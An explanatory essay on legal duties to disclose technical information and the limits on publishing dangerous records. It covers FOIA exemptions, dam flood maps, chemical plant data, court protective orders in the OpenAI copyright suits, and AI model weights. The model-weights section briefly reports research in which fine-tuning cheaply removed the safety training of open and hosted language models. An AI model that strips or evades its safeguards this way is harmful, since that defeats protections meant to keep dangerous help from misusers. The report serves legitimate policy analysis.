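# Legal duties to disclose and the hazards of publishing dual-use technical information

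## Disclosure duties, dual-use information and model weights

Many laws require people to disclose technical information to the public, to an opponent in a lawsuit, or to whoever paid for the work. Some of that information could also help someone cause great harm, and legislators and judges have developed a scattered set of rules on when its holder may or must withhold it. A dispute on Puget Sound, in Washington State, is a simple example of the conflict. In 2003 and 2004 a local resident, Glen Milner, asked the US Navy for the safety data and maps it used in storing explosives on Indian Island. The maps show the effects of hypothetical explosions, as Justice Elena Kagan explained for the Supreme Court in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Milner wanted to know how much danger the munitions posed to nearby communities, according to *Supreme Court hears arguments in Navy FOIA case*,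 by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Navy feared that a terrorist could use the same maps to plan the most damaging attack.

### Where duties to disclose come from

A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to give information to the public, an opponent in court, a funder, a contract partner or a regulator. These recipients want the information for different reasons, so a compromise that satisfies one can be useless to another. For example, a summary with the dangerous details removed may be enough for a newspaper reader but of no use to an engineer who has to testify about a design.

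Milner relied on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires a federal agency to make requested records "promptly available to any person" unless one of nine exemptions applies. Citizens need to see their government's files to judge it. Congress wrote the Act to replace an earlier provision that had become, in a phrase the Supreme Court repeated in *Milner*, more "a withholding statute than a disclosure statute".

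In a lawsuit, the parties owe the duty to disclose to each other. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which appears in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, entitles each party to any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. It is hard for a court to decide fairly when one side has all the evidence, as often happens in technical disputes, where the manufacturer holds the design files. To judge proportionality, the court considers factors including the money at stake, each side's resources and whether the burden of producing the material outweighs its likely benefit. The rule does not list danger to people outside the case as a factor, though a lawyer might try to argue that it is a kind of burden.

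Contracts create narrower duties. A company that buys complicated equipment or software may bargain for the drawings or source code so that it can repair or replace what it bought if the supplier goes out of business. Courts enforce these promises, as they do others, because the buyer paid for them and planned around them. Public agencies and charities that fund research also attach conditions to their money, and commonly expect scientists to publish their methods and share their data so that other laboratories can check the work and build on it. This expectation made the H5N1 bird flu papers awkward for the agencies that had funded the research.

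Regulators require disclosure because they cannot supervise dangers they don't know about. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. It requires certain developers of large AI models to disclose how they govern their work and handle its risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly describes transparency as the bill's "means of ensuring safety and accountability". Legislators also wrote in the bill that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

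### Hazard, and three things people confuse with it

Dual-use information is technical information that serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. Export officials tend to use "dual-use" more narrowly, for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, gives the example of a person asking a chatbot to explain the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. The same answer could help a health official fix the weaknesses or an attacker exploit them, so nobody can tell from the text alone how it will be used.

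Hazard-based withholding means lawfully refusing or limiting disclosure because others could use the information to cause harm. Holders of information also refuse for many other reasons, and their lawyers often plead several at once.

A trade secret has value because competitors do not know it. If it gets out, its owner loses money, and usually nobody is in any danger. Privacy protects the person whom a record describes, such as the patient in a medical file. Embarrassment is the discomfort of officials whose mistakes a record reveals, and a public records law exists partly to cause it. FOIA has separate exemptions for trade secrets and for personal privacy and none for embarrassment. (A civil court, by contrast, may protect a litigant from "embarrassment" under Rule 26, so the word carries weight in one setting and none in the other.)

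When disclosure is hazardous, the harm falls on strangers, who may not know that the dispute exists and seldom have a lawyer in it. An owner can license a trade secret and a patient can agree to the release of a file, but nobody can consent on behalf of the people an attacker might hurt. Milner's request was unusual in this respect because the people at risk from the maps overlapped with those who stood to learn from them.

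FOIA also lacks a general exemption for dangerous information. The closest exemptions cover classified records, records that another statute protects, and law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or safety. An official or company with a real safety concern may therefore have to argue for withholding on whatever ground is available, and one with a commercial concern has some incentive to present it as a safety concern. Both concerns can apply to the same records, since an AI company's most valuable trade secret may also be its most hazardous possession. Even if the company is sincere about the hazard, its sincerity does not show how large the hazard is.

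### Disclosure to everyone and controlled access

FOIA lets "any person" request records, and releasing a record to one requester in practice releases it to everyone. The agency must also post a released record online if it expects further requests or once people have requested it three times. Controlled access means disclosing information only to approved people, under conditions. The Navy wanted something like this for the Indian Island maps, while keeping them from the public. Its lawyer, Anthony Yang, told the Supreme Court that the maps were left unclassified partly so that local fire and police officials could have them in an emergency, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported.

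The choice matters so much because publication is permanent. A court that wrongly refuses disclosure can still order it a year later, although the delay does harm, which may be serious for people living beside an arsenal. After a wrongful publication, no order can recall all the copies. Under Rule 26, a party to litigation that has handed over privileged material by mistake can notify the recipient, who must promptly return, sequester or destroy it and try to retrieve any copies already passed on. This can work because the recipients are few, known and subject to a judge's power, unlike the people who download a file from the internet.

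### What model weights are

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. During training, the developer's computers run the model over huge quantities of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights until its outputs improve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report on the release of advanced models, describes weights as the numerical parameters "that define a model's behaviour". The weights are enough to run the model when combined with its architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

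An official can black out a paragraph of a report but can't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, in the same way, because that knowledge isn't stored in a separate part of the weights file.

Most people who use AI never handle the model's weights. They type requests into an app, or write software that sends requests over the internet through an API, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answers. This gives the developer a good deal of control, because it can log requests, filter answers, flag abnormal activity, shut the system down and fix flaws for all users at once. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

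Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on a private or rented computer, where the developer cannot see how it is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that the developer can then neither detect abuse nor trace it to a source. The holder can also fine-tune away the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes several experiments that did this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples to get a similar result.

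Hosting a model does not guarantee that its protections will hold. *MAIAM* also describes work by Zhan and colleagues, who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service. The developer of a hosted model can at least close such a gap once it finds out. Having the weights of a very large model, meanwhile, is not much use without the machines to run it. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the biggest downloadable models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise.

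Querying is thus a form of controlled access that a map or a scientific paper does not allow. Millions of people can use a model without having a copy of it, whereas anyone who uses the Navy's maps sees what is on them. In the chapter *Structured access* (2022), Toby Shevlane used this difference between sharing information and granting access to a tool to argue for arm's-length, controlled interaction with AI systems. Shevlane also addressed the objection that this centralises power in the hands of the developers. A court or regulator can find out how a model answers certain questions by querying it, but Tse and colleagues note that some research into how a model works inside requires the parameters themselves, not just an API.

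An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions, which are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence expressly forbade it. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot recall them once they are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and post it elsewhere.

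Model weights fit the definition of dual-use information well. Researchers use open weights to study how models work and to check developers' claims, and a hospital can run an open model on its own premises without sending patient data to anyone. It is harder to judge a release's marginal risk, the usual term for the risk it creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. That depends partly on what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gave the lag as "only several months". If that is right, keeping one company's weights private may only delay the free release of a comparable model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*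 also acknowledges a weakness in measuring marginal risk, which is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount and still produce a large total.

### Four questions for every mechanism

The rules that allow or compel withholding are spread across statutes, court rules and regulations that their drafters never meant to fit together. They can be compared by asking who may invoke the rule, what that person must show, who reviews the decision, and what the holder must still disclose. The answers for two of the most common American procedures follow.

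| Question | Refusing a FOIA request | Protective order in a federal civil case |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it? | The agency that has the record | A party, or anyone from whom a party seeks evidence |
| What must they show? | That an exemption covers the record and, unless another law forbids release, that the agency reasonably foresees harm to the interest behind the exemption | Good cause to protect someone from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense |
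| Who reviews it? | A federal district judge, who decides the matter afresh and may inspect the record in private | The judge in the case makes the decision in the first place |
| What must they still disclose? | Every part that the agency can reasonably separate from the exempt parts | Whatever the judge allows, which may be nothing, or everything to a few named people |

The first row does not include the people a disclosure might endanger, so someone else, with interests of their own, has to raise the danger for them. The second row matters because hazard is a prediction, and there is nearly always little evidence about what an unknown attacker would do with a document. When evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose, and FOIA puts that burden on the agency. Review can matter as much as the standard itself, because a demanding test does little if no one can overrule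 the official who applies it.

Both columns concern a holder who would rather not disclose. Other mechanisms restrict a person who wants to publish, and the First Amendment applies to those. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication, such as the 1979 court order against a magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb. In American courts, any such restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", a Supreme Court phrase quoted in CECC's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. This suspicion has roots in the English licensing system, under which nobody could print anything without the approval of state or church until the system lapsed in 1695.

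## Freedom of information requests for dangerous records

Anyone can make a FOIA request by letter or online form. The requester must describe the records well enough for the agency's staff to find them, but does not have to give a reason for wanting them. A dispute over two dams on the Rio Grande went through nearly every later stage. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a non-profit organisation, wanted to publicise what it believed was a small federal agency's bad management of the dams. Judge Kavanaugh (2014) set out the history in *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. United States Section*, an opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

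### From the request to the courtroom

FOIA covers records that an agency holds, so it excludes most data that scientists produce with federal grants and keep in their own files. The agency's search must be reasonable but need not be perfect. In the dam case, the US Section of the International Boundary and Water Commission released many records on the Amistad and Falcon dams. But it at first told PEER that it did not know of an expert report on Amistad's possible structural deficiencies, and it missed a set of flood maps. PEER appealed within the agency, as requesters normally must before they can sue, and the agency found both in a second search.

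Officials then compare each record with the nine exemptions. If only part of a record is exempt, they remove that part and release the rest. The US Section withheld only portions of its emergency plans for a dam failure, but it withheld the flood maps, which show which areas and populations a dam break would affect and how soon the water would reach them. Removing parts of such a map does not work well because its purpose is to show the sensitive information.

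To withhold a record, the agency must usually also foresee harm from disclosure, a requirement that Congress added to FOIA in 2016. Attorney General Eric Holder had already asked agencies to apply a similar test as a matter of policy, and the Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* repeated a warning against withholding on "speculative or abstract fears". The amendment lets requesters enforce the requirement in court. It probably matters less for dangerous records than for records such as old policy memos, because an official who withholds a flood map for fear of an attack has already identified a harm. It does not apply to records that another statute protects, which include some of the most hazardous ones.

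A requester who loses the internal appeal can sue in a federal district court. The agency then files a sworn statement from an official who describes the record and predicts what would happen if it were released. The requester has to answer without seeing the record, and judges decide most cases on these papers, without a trial. FOIA requires the judge to decide afresh, but in national security cases the D.C. Circuit has "consistently deferred to executive affidavits predicting harm", as Kavanaugh acknowledged. Judges therefore give an official's prediction a lot of weight, even though the agency formally has the burden of proof.

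When PEER sued, the US Section was relying mainly on Exemption 2 to withhold the documents PEER had requested. Shortly afterwards, the Supreme Court decided Glen Milner's case about the Indian Island explosives maps, and the US Section had to find other grounds for withholding PEER's documents.

### The exemption that agencies built and lost

Exemption 2 covers matters "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency" and doesn't mention danger. In 1976 the Supreme Court read it as mainly sparing agencies the work of assembling rules on parking and sick leave for public inspection. The Court said this reading held at least where disclosure would not risk "circumvention of agency regulation".

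The D.C. Circuit made the caveat into a rule in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), a case about a manual for training government agents in surveillance. Under *Crooker*, an agency could withhold a predominantly internal record if its release would significantly risk circumvention of regulations or statutes. Lawyers called this use of Exemption 2 "High 2" and its use for routine matters such as parking and sick leave "Low 2". Three other appeals courts adopted the approach.

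High 2 came closest to being a general FOIA exemption for dangerous information. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Milner v. Department of Navy* (2011) lists some of the records it had protected, including blueprints of Agriculture Department buildings that store biological agents, documents that would help hackers get into NASA's computers, and prison guidelines for storing hazardous chemicals. In 2003 a court in California also let the Customs Service withhold the number of inspections at the port of Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to the Justice Department's *Brief Description of Recent FOIA Litigation*. The judge accepted that terrorists could use the number to work out the inspection rate and send containers to the weaker ports.

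Agencies also applied Exemption 2 too broadly. The Forest Service wrongly invoked it several times to withhold information about birds' nesting sites. The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that agencies' use of the exemption rose 344 percent between 1998 and 2006, while their use of all exemptions combined rose 83 percent. Justice Elena Kagan cited both facts in *Milner*, though she accepted that many of the refusals were appropriate.

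Milner wanted the Navy's Explosive Safety Quantity Distance information. These records set minimum distances between stores of explosives so that one detonation does not set off another. Two lower courts had ruled for the Navy under High 2, and the appeals court shared the Navy's fear of a terrorist attack.

Kagan, writing for eight of the nine justices, reasoned that "personnel" ordinarily refers to human resources, as in "personnel department", so a chart of explosions is not a personnel rule. She wrote that reading High 2 into Exemption 2 required "taking a red pen to the statute". The government argued that Congress had approved *Crooker* in 1986, when it borrowed the circumvention test for Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques and guidelines. Kagan concluded the opposite, because Congress would have had no reason to amend 7(E) if Exemption 2 already protected all such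 records. The government also proposed reading "personnel rules" as rules *for* personnel. Kagan rejected this because employees carry out everything an agency does, so the exemption would cover nearly all of its internal rules.

Writing for the majority, Kagan acknowledged "the strength of the Navy's interest" and said the Court had no reason to question the Navy's account of the danger of releasing the maps. The Navy lost because Congress had not written the exemption it needed. Kagan noted that the Navy could try classifying the maps, using other exemptions, or asking Congress to act.

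Breyer, the lone dissenter, thought these alternatives were weak. He argued that building plans and computer passwords might not count as law enforcement records, that classification takes time and hinders sharing plans with local fire and police departments, and that a busy Congress might be slow to act. He would have kept a reading that had worked tolerably for 30 years. His worry about gaps in the exemptions was reasonable, but Congress acted sooner than he expected, at least for the military.

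### Congress's replacement for the Defense Department

On December 31, 2011, less than ten months after the ruling, a new section of the military code became law, allowing the Secretary of Defense to exempt "critical infrastructure security information" from FOIA. The U.S. Code's *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain critical infrastructure security information* (2018) defines this as sensitive but unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities that, if exploited, would likely cause significant disruption or damage to the department's operations or property. The definition expressly includes "explosives safety information (including storage and handling)", so it covers Milner's maps.

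The Secretary must also find that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the case for preventing it. Most FOIA exemptions for security records have no such test, so a record that fits one can be withheld however badly the neighbours need it. Under the new section their need counts, but the department judges the balance and can withhold the record if the two sides are equal. The Secretary must put the decision and its reasons in writing and provide them to anyone who asks.

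The department's first decision under the law concerned Milner's maps. In June 2012 Michael L. Rhodes, the department's Director of Administration and Management, wrote that the interest of residents near the base was "not insignificant" but the likely harm was "much more significant", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government adapts to loss of “High 2” exemption*. Guidelines issued that August required Rhodes's office to ask each requester for a statement of the public interest before deciding, and to publish it with the decision.

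The trial court indicated that it would probably uphold the decision, and Milner settled. The Navy paid more than $75,000 towards his legal fees. It never released the maps, but it gave him about 20 more pages of documents and restored passages it had deleted from others. According to one document, if a munitions ship caught fire, the Navy would try to move it out into the water and scuttle it before it exploded. Milner combined the new material with public maps of the base to get a better idea of the danger to the community. His lawyer, David Mann, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that they had got the information they were looking for, though not in the format they wanted.

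Congress has since widened the law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Secretary may designate information in advance, even while staff are still creating it. Information that the department shares with a state or local government stays under the department's control, and once the Secretary has made a written determination, no state or local records law can force its release. This meets Breyer's concern about first responders, because the department can give a map to a fire chief without making it public. A resident's request to the fire department for the same map can still trigger the Secretary's review.

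Civilian agencies got no such statute and had to rely on the other exemptions. They cited Exemption 2 to withhold records 79,544 times in 2009 and 24,440 times in 2011. The Justice Department had advised them to look for substitutes, so the drop does not show that they released more. Three years after the ruling, Christopher Julka, the Navy's FOIA policy lead, wrote in *Alternatives to FOIA Exemption “High 2”* that the ruling might give the public greater access, "though not necessarily and possibly at the cost of longer processing times".

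### Exemption 7(F) and danger to life

Of the exemptions, 7(F) comes closest to addressing hazard explicitly. It applies to records "compiled for law enforcement purposes" if an agency can reasonably expect their release to endanger the life or safety of "any individual". Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority in *Milner* but wrote separately to recommend that the Navy use this exemption. He thought agencies could usually show the danger of releasing security information easily but would find the law enforcement purpose harder to show. He argued that law enforcement includes preventing crime and keeping places secure, and that a record can qualify even if someone first made it for another reason. For example, an architect's building plan could become a law enforcement record once officials collect it and give it to the police for security.

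Agencies had already used the exemption for flood maps. In September 2001 Living Rivers, an environmental group in Utah and Arizona, asked the Bureau of Reclamation what would happen if Glen Canyon Dam burst. Grossman (2007) reported in *The flow of information* that the group wanted to argue for decommissioning certain dams and to find out how strict agencies had become after that month's attacks. Water from a breach at Glen Canyon could flood Lake Mead and possibly break Hoover Dam downstream.

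A federal judge in Utah ruled in 2003 that the maps did not fit High 2, because they contained no rules or instructions for the bureau's staff, and did not fit 7(E), because they were not law enforcement techniques or guidelines. The judge still allowed the bureau to withhold them under 7(F), because they could help someone plan an attack that would kill people in the flood zones. Living Rivers did not appeal. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Appeals Court Radically Expands FOIA Safety Exemption*, the ruling therefore had little value as a precedent, but other agencies cited it anyway.

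The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, read the exemption much more narrowly in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Department of Defense*, an opinion by John Gleeson (2008). The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had requested photographs of American soldiers abusing detainees in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a trial judge ordered the Defense Department to release 21 of them. The department argued on appeal that publication would endanger American troops, their allies and civilians in both countries. The judges agreed that the word "individual" in the exemption could be flexible but found it "not vacuous". They declined to apply the exemption to a group so large that the risk to any one member was speculative.

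In 2009 Congress passed a law that let the Secretary of Defense withhold such photographs. The Supreme Court then vacated the decision that had adopted this reading, without rejecting its reasoning, so that the lower court could take the new law into account. The Second Circuit's *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Defense* (2018) upheld the withholding of further photographs under that law.

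The disagreement over "any individual" is important for dual-use information. A flood map endangers people in a valley, whom an agency could in principle list. Instructions for spreading a virus could endanger almost anyone, so there is no specific group at risk. If an agency must identify such a group, it will have the most trouble withholding information about the most widespread hazards, which seems backwards. But the Second Circuit had a good reason for caution. If a diffuse risk to a huge population is enough, officials can withhold evidence of their own misconduct on the ground that it will make people angry. The photographs were also not dual-use in the ordinary sense, because nobody could have used them as a tool or a plan.

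The D.C. Circuit took the broad view in PEER's case. Kavanaugh pointed out that the text covers "any individual", and held that an agency need only show it "reasonably estimated that sensitive information could be misused for nefarious ends". An agency does not need concrete evidence in every case, but the US Section had some. A Homeland Security alert described an alleged plot by drug traffickers to blow up Falcon Dam. According to the alert, the traffickers had warned some local residents to leave. Kavanaugh added that the US Section would have won even under the Second Circuit's test, because that court had suggested that the population below a dam was specific enough.

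PEER had also argued that the US Section was not a law enforcement agency. The court answered that the exemption depends on the record's purpose, not the agency's job, and that preventing attacks on a dam is a law enforcement purpose. It upheld the deletions from the emergency plans under Exemption 7(E) and called that exemption's risk-of-circumvention requirement "a relatively low bar".

A record must still have a law enforcement purpose to be withheld, so PEER's lawyer, Paula Dinerstein, exaggerated a little when she complained that this standard would let almost any agency withhold maps, assessments "and even phonebooks" if an official could imagine a criminal use for them. A virology study in a health agency's files would not qualify merely because its contents were frightening. But an agency need only have created, gathered or used the record for law enforcement at some time before it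 claims the exemption, so it might be able to make the study qualify by passing it to security officials, perhaps even after a request arrives.

The expert report on Amistad Dam discussed possible defects in the foundation and embankment, which residents would want to know about and an attacker might too. Yet the US Section defended withholding it under Exemption 5, which protects an agency's internal deliberations, and not on safety grounds. The appeals court sent the question of whether Exemption 5 applied back to the trial judge to find out whether Mexican officials had helped write the report, because their involvement might take it outside the exemption.

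### Exemption 3 and the chemical plants

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold a record that another statute protects. That statute must either forbid disclosure outright or give specific criteria for withholding, and if Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must mention Exemption 3 by name. The agency has to show only that the statute qualifies and covers the record. Because Congress has already judged the danger, neither the judge nor the requester can reopen that question for individual records.

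Many statutes exempt security-related information from disclosure. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* describes laws on aviation, ports, drinking water and critical infrastructure, several of which Congress passed or strengthened soon after September 2001. In *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003), the Justice Department told agencies that the infrastructure law covers information obtained by the new Department of Homeland Security. Legislators have also used disclosure exemptions to encourage companies to report AI incidents.

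The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 restricts the release of records about select agents, the government's term for listed pathogens and toxins that pose a severe threat, such as anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that keep these agents must register with the government. The Act bars the agencies that run the programme from releasing, under the Freedom of Information Act, records that identify which laboratory holds which agent or that reveal its security measures. It also protects laboratories' notices of thefts, losses and accidental releases. Agencies may withhold identifying parts of inspection reports only if they determine that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. The Act does not make research on these pathogens secret. Its restrictions make it harder for thieves to find out where the agents are kept, but people who live near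 a laboratory may also be unable to learn what it stores or whether anything has escaped.

Congress tried a compromise between releasing and withholding information about chemical plants. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require plants holding large amounts of hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans. Each plan includes a worst-case scenario, estimating how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. The EPA initially planned to post the full plans online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. The EPA agreed not to post the worst-case data, but anyone could still have requested the database under FOIA and posted it.

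The Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of August 1999 exempted plants' worst-case accident data from FOIA, at first for a year, and required the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of public access before writing permanent rules. The rules, issued in August 2000, required at least 50 federal reading rooms around the country, where visitors who show identification and sign in can read the scenarios on paper and take notes but not make copies. Each person may see the data for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, in addition to those in the local emergency planning area where they live or work. The rules also called for a service to tell people whether an accident might affect a particular address.

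This is an unusual form of controlled access because members of the public need neither approval nor a professional reason. The arrangement works by making it slow to collect information in bulk. A resident can find out about a nearby plant in an afternoon, but ranking every plant in the country by likely deaths would take years of visits or a large group of helpers. The arrangement offers little protection against an attacker who has already picked a plant. It also burdens honest readers who live far from a reading room or whose work, like that of many journalists and researchers, depends on comparing thousands of plants.

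The 1999 restriction did not cover the rest of each plan, including the plant's location, its chemicals and its accident history. In 2024 EPA put much of this material into a searchable online tool. Industry groups objected on security grounds, and in March 2025 the agency announced it would reconsider the chemical safety rule it had adopted the year before. It took the tool offline that spring. People can still get the information by visiting a reading room or filing a FOIA request, but these are the slower channels that Congress designed for the worst-case scenarios.

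### Classified records and company secrets

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act protects properly classified records. An official may classify information only if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into a category listed in a presidential order. The categories include weapons of mass destruction and the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. An agency can generally classify a record even after someone has requested it, and judges rarely second-guess a classification. In 1981, the exemption helped the Navy avoid publishing an environmental review of possible nuclear weapons storage in Hawaii.

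Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from outside the government. After *Milner*, the Justice Department suggested using it to withhold a company's plans of a nuclear power plant, partly on the theory that disclosure would make the agency's safety programme less effective. The Supreme Court changed the test in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Judges now ask mainly whether the owner customarily and actually keeps the information private. If an agency held a copy of a company's model weights, the company could therefore invoke the exemption without proving that the weights were dangerous. But hazardous information may get no protection under Exemption 4 if its owner has not kept it private.

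### The people downstream

Withholding records can also endanger people, and the flood maps are the clearest case. Hardly anyone plans to blow up a dam, but dams leak and fail on their own, and residents who don't know they live in a flood zone can't prepare or press for repairs. When PEER sued, it argued in *Safety of Rio Grande Dams in Question* that secrecy was leaving communities on both sides of the border "in the dark" about the chances of a flood. John Weisheit of Living Rivers told Grossman that flood maps "don't tell you how to destroy" a dam, only what happens if it breaks.

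The agencies reply that consequences are exactly what an attacker wants to know. Kavanaugh wrote that flood maps would help terrorists decide whether a dam was worth attacking and which one to choose, and that the emergency plans could help them obstruct a rescue. Officials can also give the material to police and emergency services, who would organise an evacuation. That is some comfort, but it assumes that the officials are competent and candid, which PEER doubted.

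Grossman describes two disputes with the Army Corps of Engineers which suggest that agencies sometimes withhold more than they need to. In autumn 2006, newspapers in Tennessee and Kentucky asked for digital flood maps of Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky, whose failure could cause $2 billion of damage in Nashville alone. The Corps refused on security grounds, although it had put paper copies in local libraries. It posted the maps in March 2007, after a newspaper and a college had already published versions of them, saying it was worried about errors and outdated copies in circulation. By then, the refusal did little to keep the information from a determined attacker, and it may have left residents relying on worse maps.

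The other dispute concerned the Herbert Hoover Dike around Lake Okeechobee in Florida, where flooding from a 1928 hurricane killed more than 2,500 people. In December 2005 Robert P. King of *The Palm Beach Post* asked the Corps for a database of the dike's past faults. The Corps refused, citing the Living Rivers decision. The following May a state-funded engineering study found that the dike posed a "grave and imminent danger" to residents. The Corps released flood maps of the area that August but continued to withhold the database, which a spokeswoman said gave the GPS locations of the spots most vulnerable to a breach.

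That line is easier to defend than the one the courts drew in the Glen Canyon and Rio Grande cases. Residents need to know where the water would go and whether the dike is sound. They seldom need the coordinates of each weak spot, which would be more useful to a saboteur. An independent engineer checking the Corps's repairs would need those coordinates, but FOIA gives an agency no way to release them to that engineer alone.

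## Court orders and contract claims for technical secrets

A judge in a civil lawsuit can let one engineer see the coordinates of a dike's weak spots and keep them from everyone else, which the Army Corps of Engineers could not do under FOIA. Litigants rely on this power every day, mostly to protect commercial secrets. Some of the most elaborate recent examples come from the copyright suits against OpenAI. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other newspapers and several groups of authors also sued. The plaintiffs wanted OpenAI's source code, training data and logs of users' conversations with ChatGPT.

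### How a litigant gets an opponent's files

Discovery is the exchange of evidence before trial. One side sends a written request, and the other normally has 30 days to hand over the material or object that it is irrelevant or would cost more to produce than it is worth to the case. The lawyers must try to settle any disagreement themselves. If they fail, the requesting side can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production.

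In federal court, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial matters, often rules on the motion. The losing side can file an objection with the district judge in charge of the case, who will overturn the ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Most objections fail, but in February 2026 a district judge set aside an order that would have made OpenAI's in-house lawyers disclose their messages about deleted training datasets (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says*).

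Technical evidence is often plainly relevant, so the parties mostly argue about how much the other side should get and on what conditions. In a California case, OpenAI offered a group of authors only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a dataset it had used to train GPT-4. The authors replied that they would miss some of the copying. OpenAI also objected that a full copy would end up on a less secure system. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the judge ordered OpenAI in January 2025 to produce the whole dataset, but let it keep the size and technical details sealed and told the parties to file an updated security protocol.

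Judges usually handle a sensitive file by issuing a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. They seldom refuse access outright, because a party who cannot see the evidence may lose a good case. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure specifically allows a judge to order that a trade secret be revealed "only in a specified way".

A protective order also stops people from publishing what they have read, but the Supreme Court declined to treat it like a prior restraint in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). A newspaper that had been sued wanted to print information about a religious group that it had obtained through the lawsuit. The newspaper had the information only because a court had forced the group to provide it, so a judge with good cause could forbid publication. The newspaper could still print the same facts if it learned them some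 other way.

### Levels of protection

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) sets the rules for several of the authors' cases in New York. The parties negotiated it, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it that March. Each side labels its own material, and an opponent who thinks a label is too strict can ask the judge to decide. Lawyers, experts and employees may read "confidential" documents if they need them for the case. The "attorneys' eyes only" label excludes nearly all of the opponent's staff, apart from designated in-house lawyers. A separate label covers source code, the human-readable text of a program. A company may use either of these two stricter labels only if it faces "a substantial risk of serious harm" that a milder restriction would not prevent.

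Only outside lawyers and up to three outside experts may inspect the source code. They give five business days' notice and go to a room, usually at the offices of the company or its lawyers, where the code is on a computer with no network connection. They must leave phones, cameras and drives outside. They can type notes on another machine but may not copy any code, and the company's staff may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody does. The experts can ask for printouts of up to 50 consecutive pages, which they must keep locked up and may send only by hand or courier.

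In 2024, the parties in the California case adopted a similar arrangement for OpenAI's training data. Futurism reported that the authors' representatives could view the data on an isolated computer in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

Before an expert sees the most sensitive material in the New York cases, the lawyers must check that the expert has never worked for the company or a competitor. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI products to sell or offer to the public, so a large share of the people who know how such systems work fail this check. Lawyers can still propose one of them, but must name the person and give the company ten days to object.

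Within 60 days of the end of the case, everyone must return or destroy the protected material, although they may keep archival copies of some papers, including expert reports. A person who wilfully breaks the rules may be punished for contempt of court. Under Rule 37, a judge can also make the offending side pay its opponent's costs, exclude its evidence, treat disputed facts as proved against it or, for a serious violation, enter judgment for the other side.

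Most breaches are probably careless. During a patent fight between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm failed to black out the terms of Apple's patent licence with Nokia in an expert's report, and dozens of Samsung employees gained access to them. A judge ordered the firm to reimburse Apple and Nokia about $2 million in legal costs. Money is a reasonable remedy for a leaked licence fee, but it would do little for people injured by someone using a leaked design.

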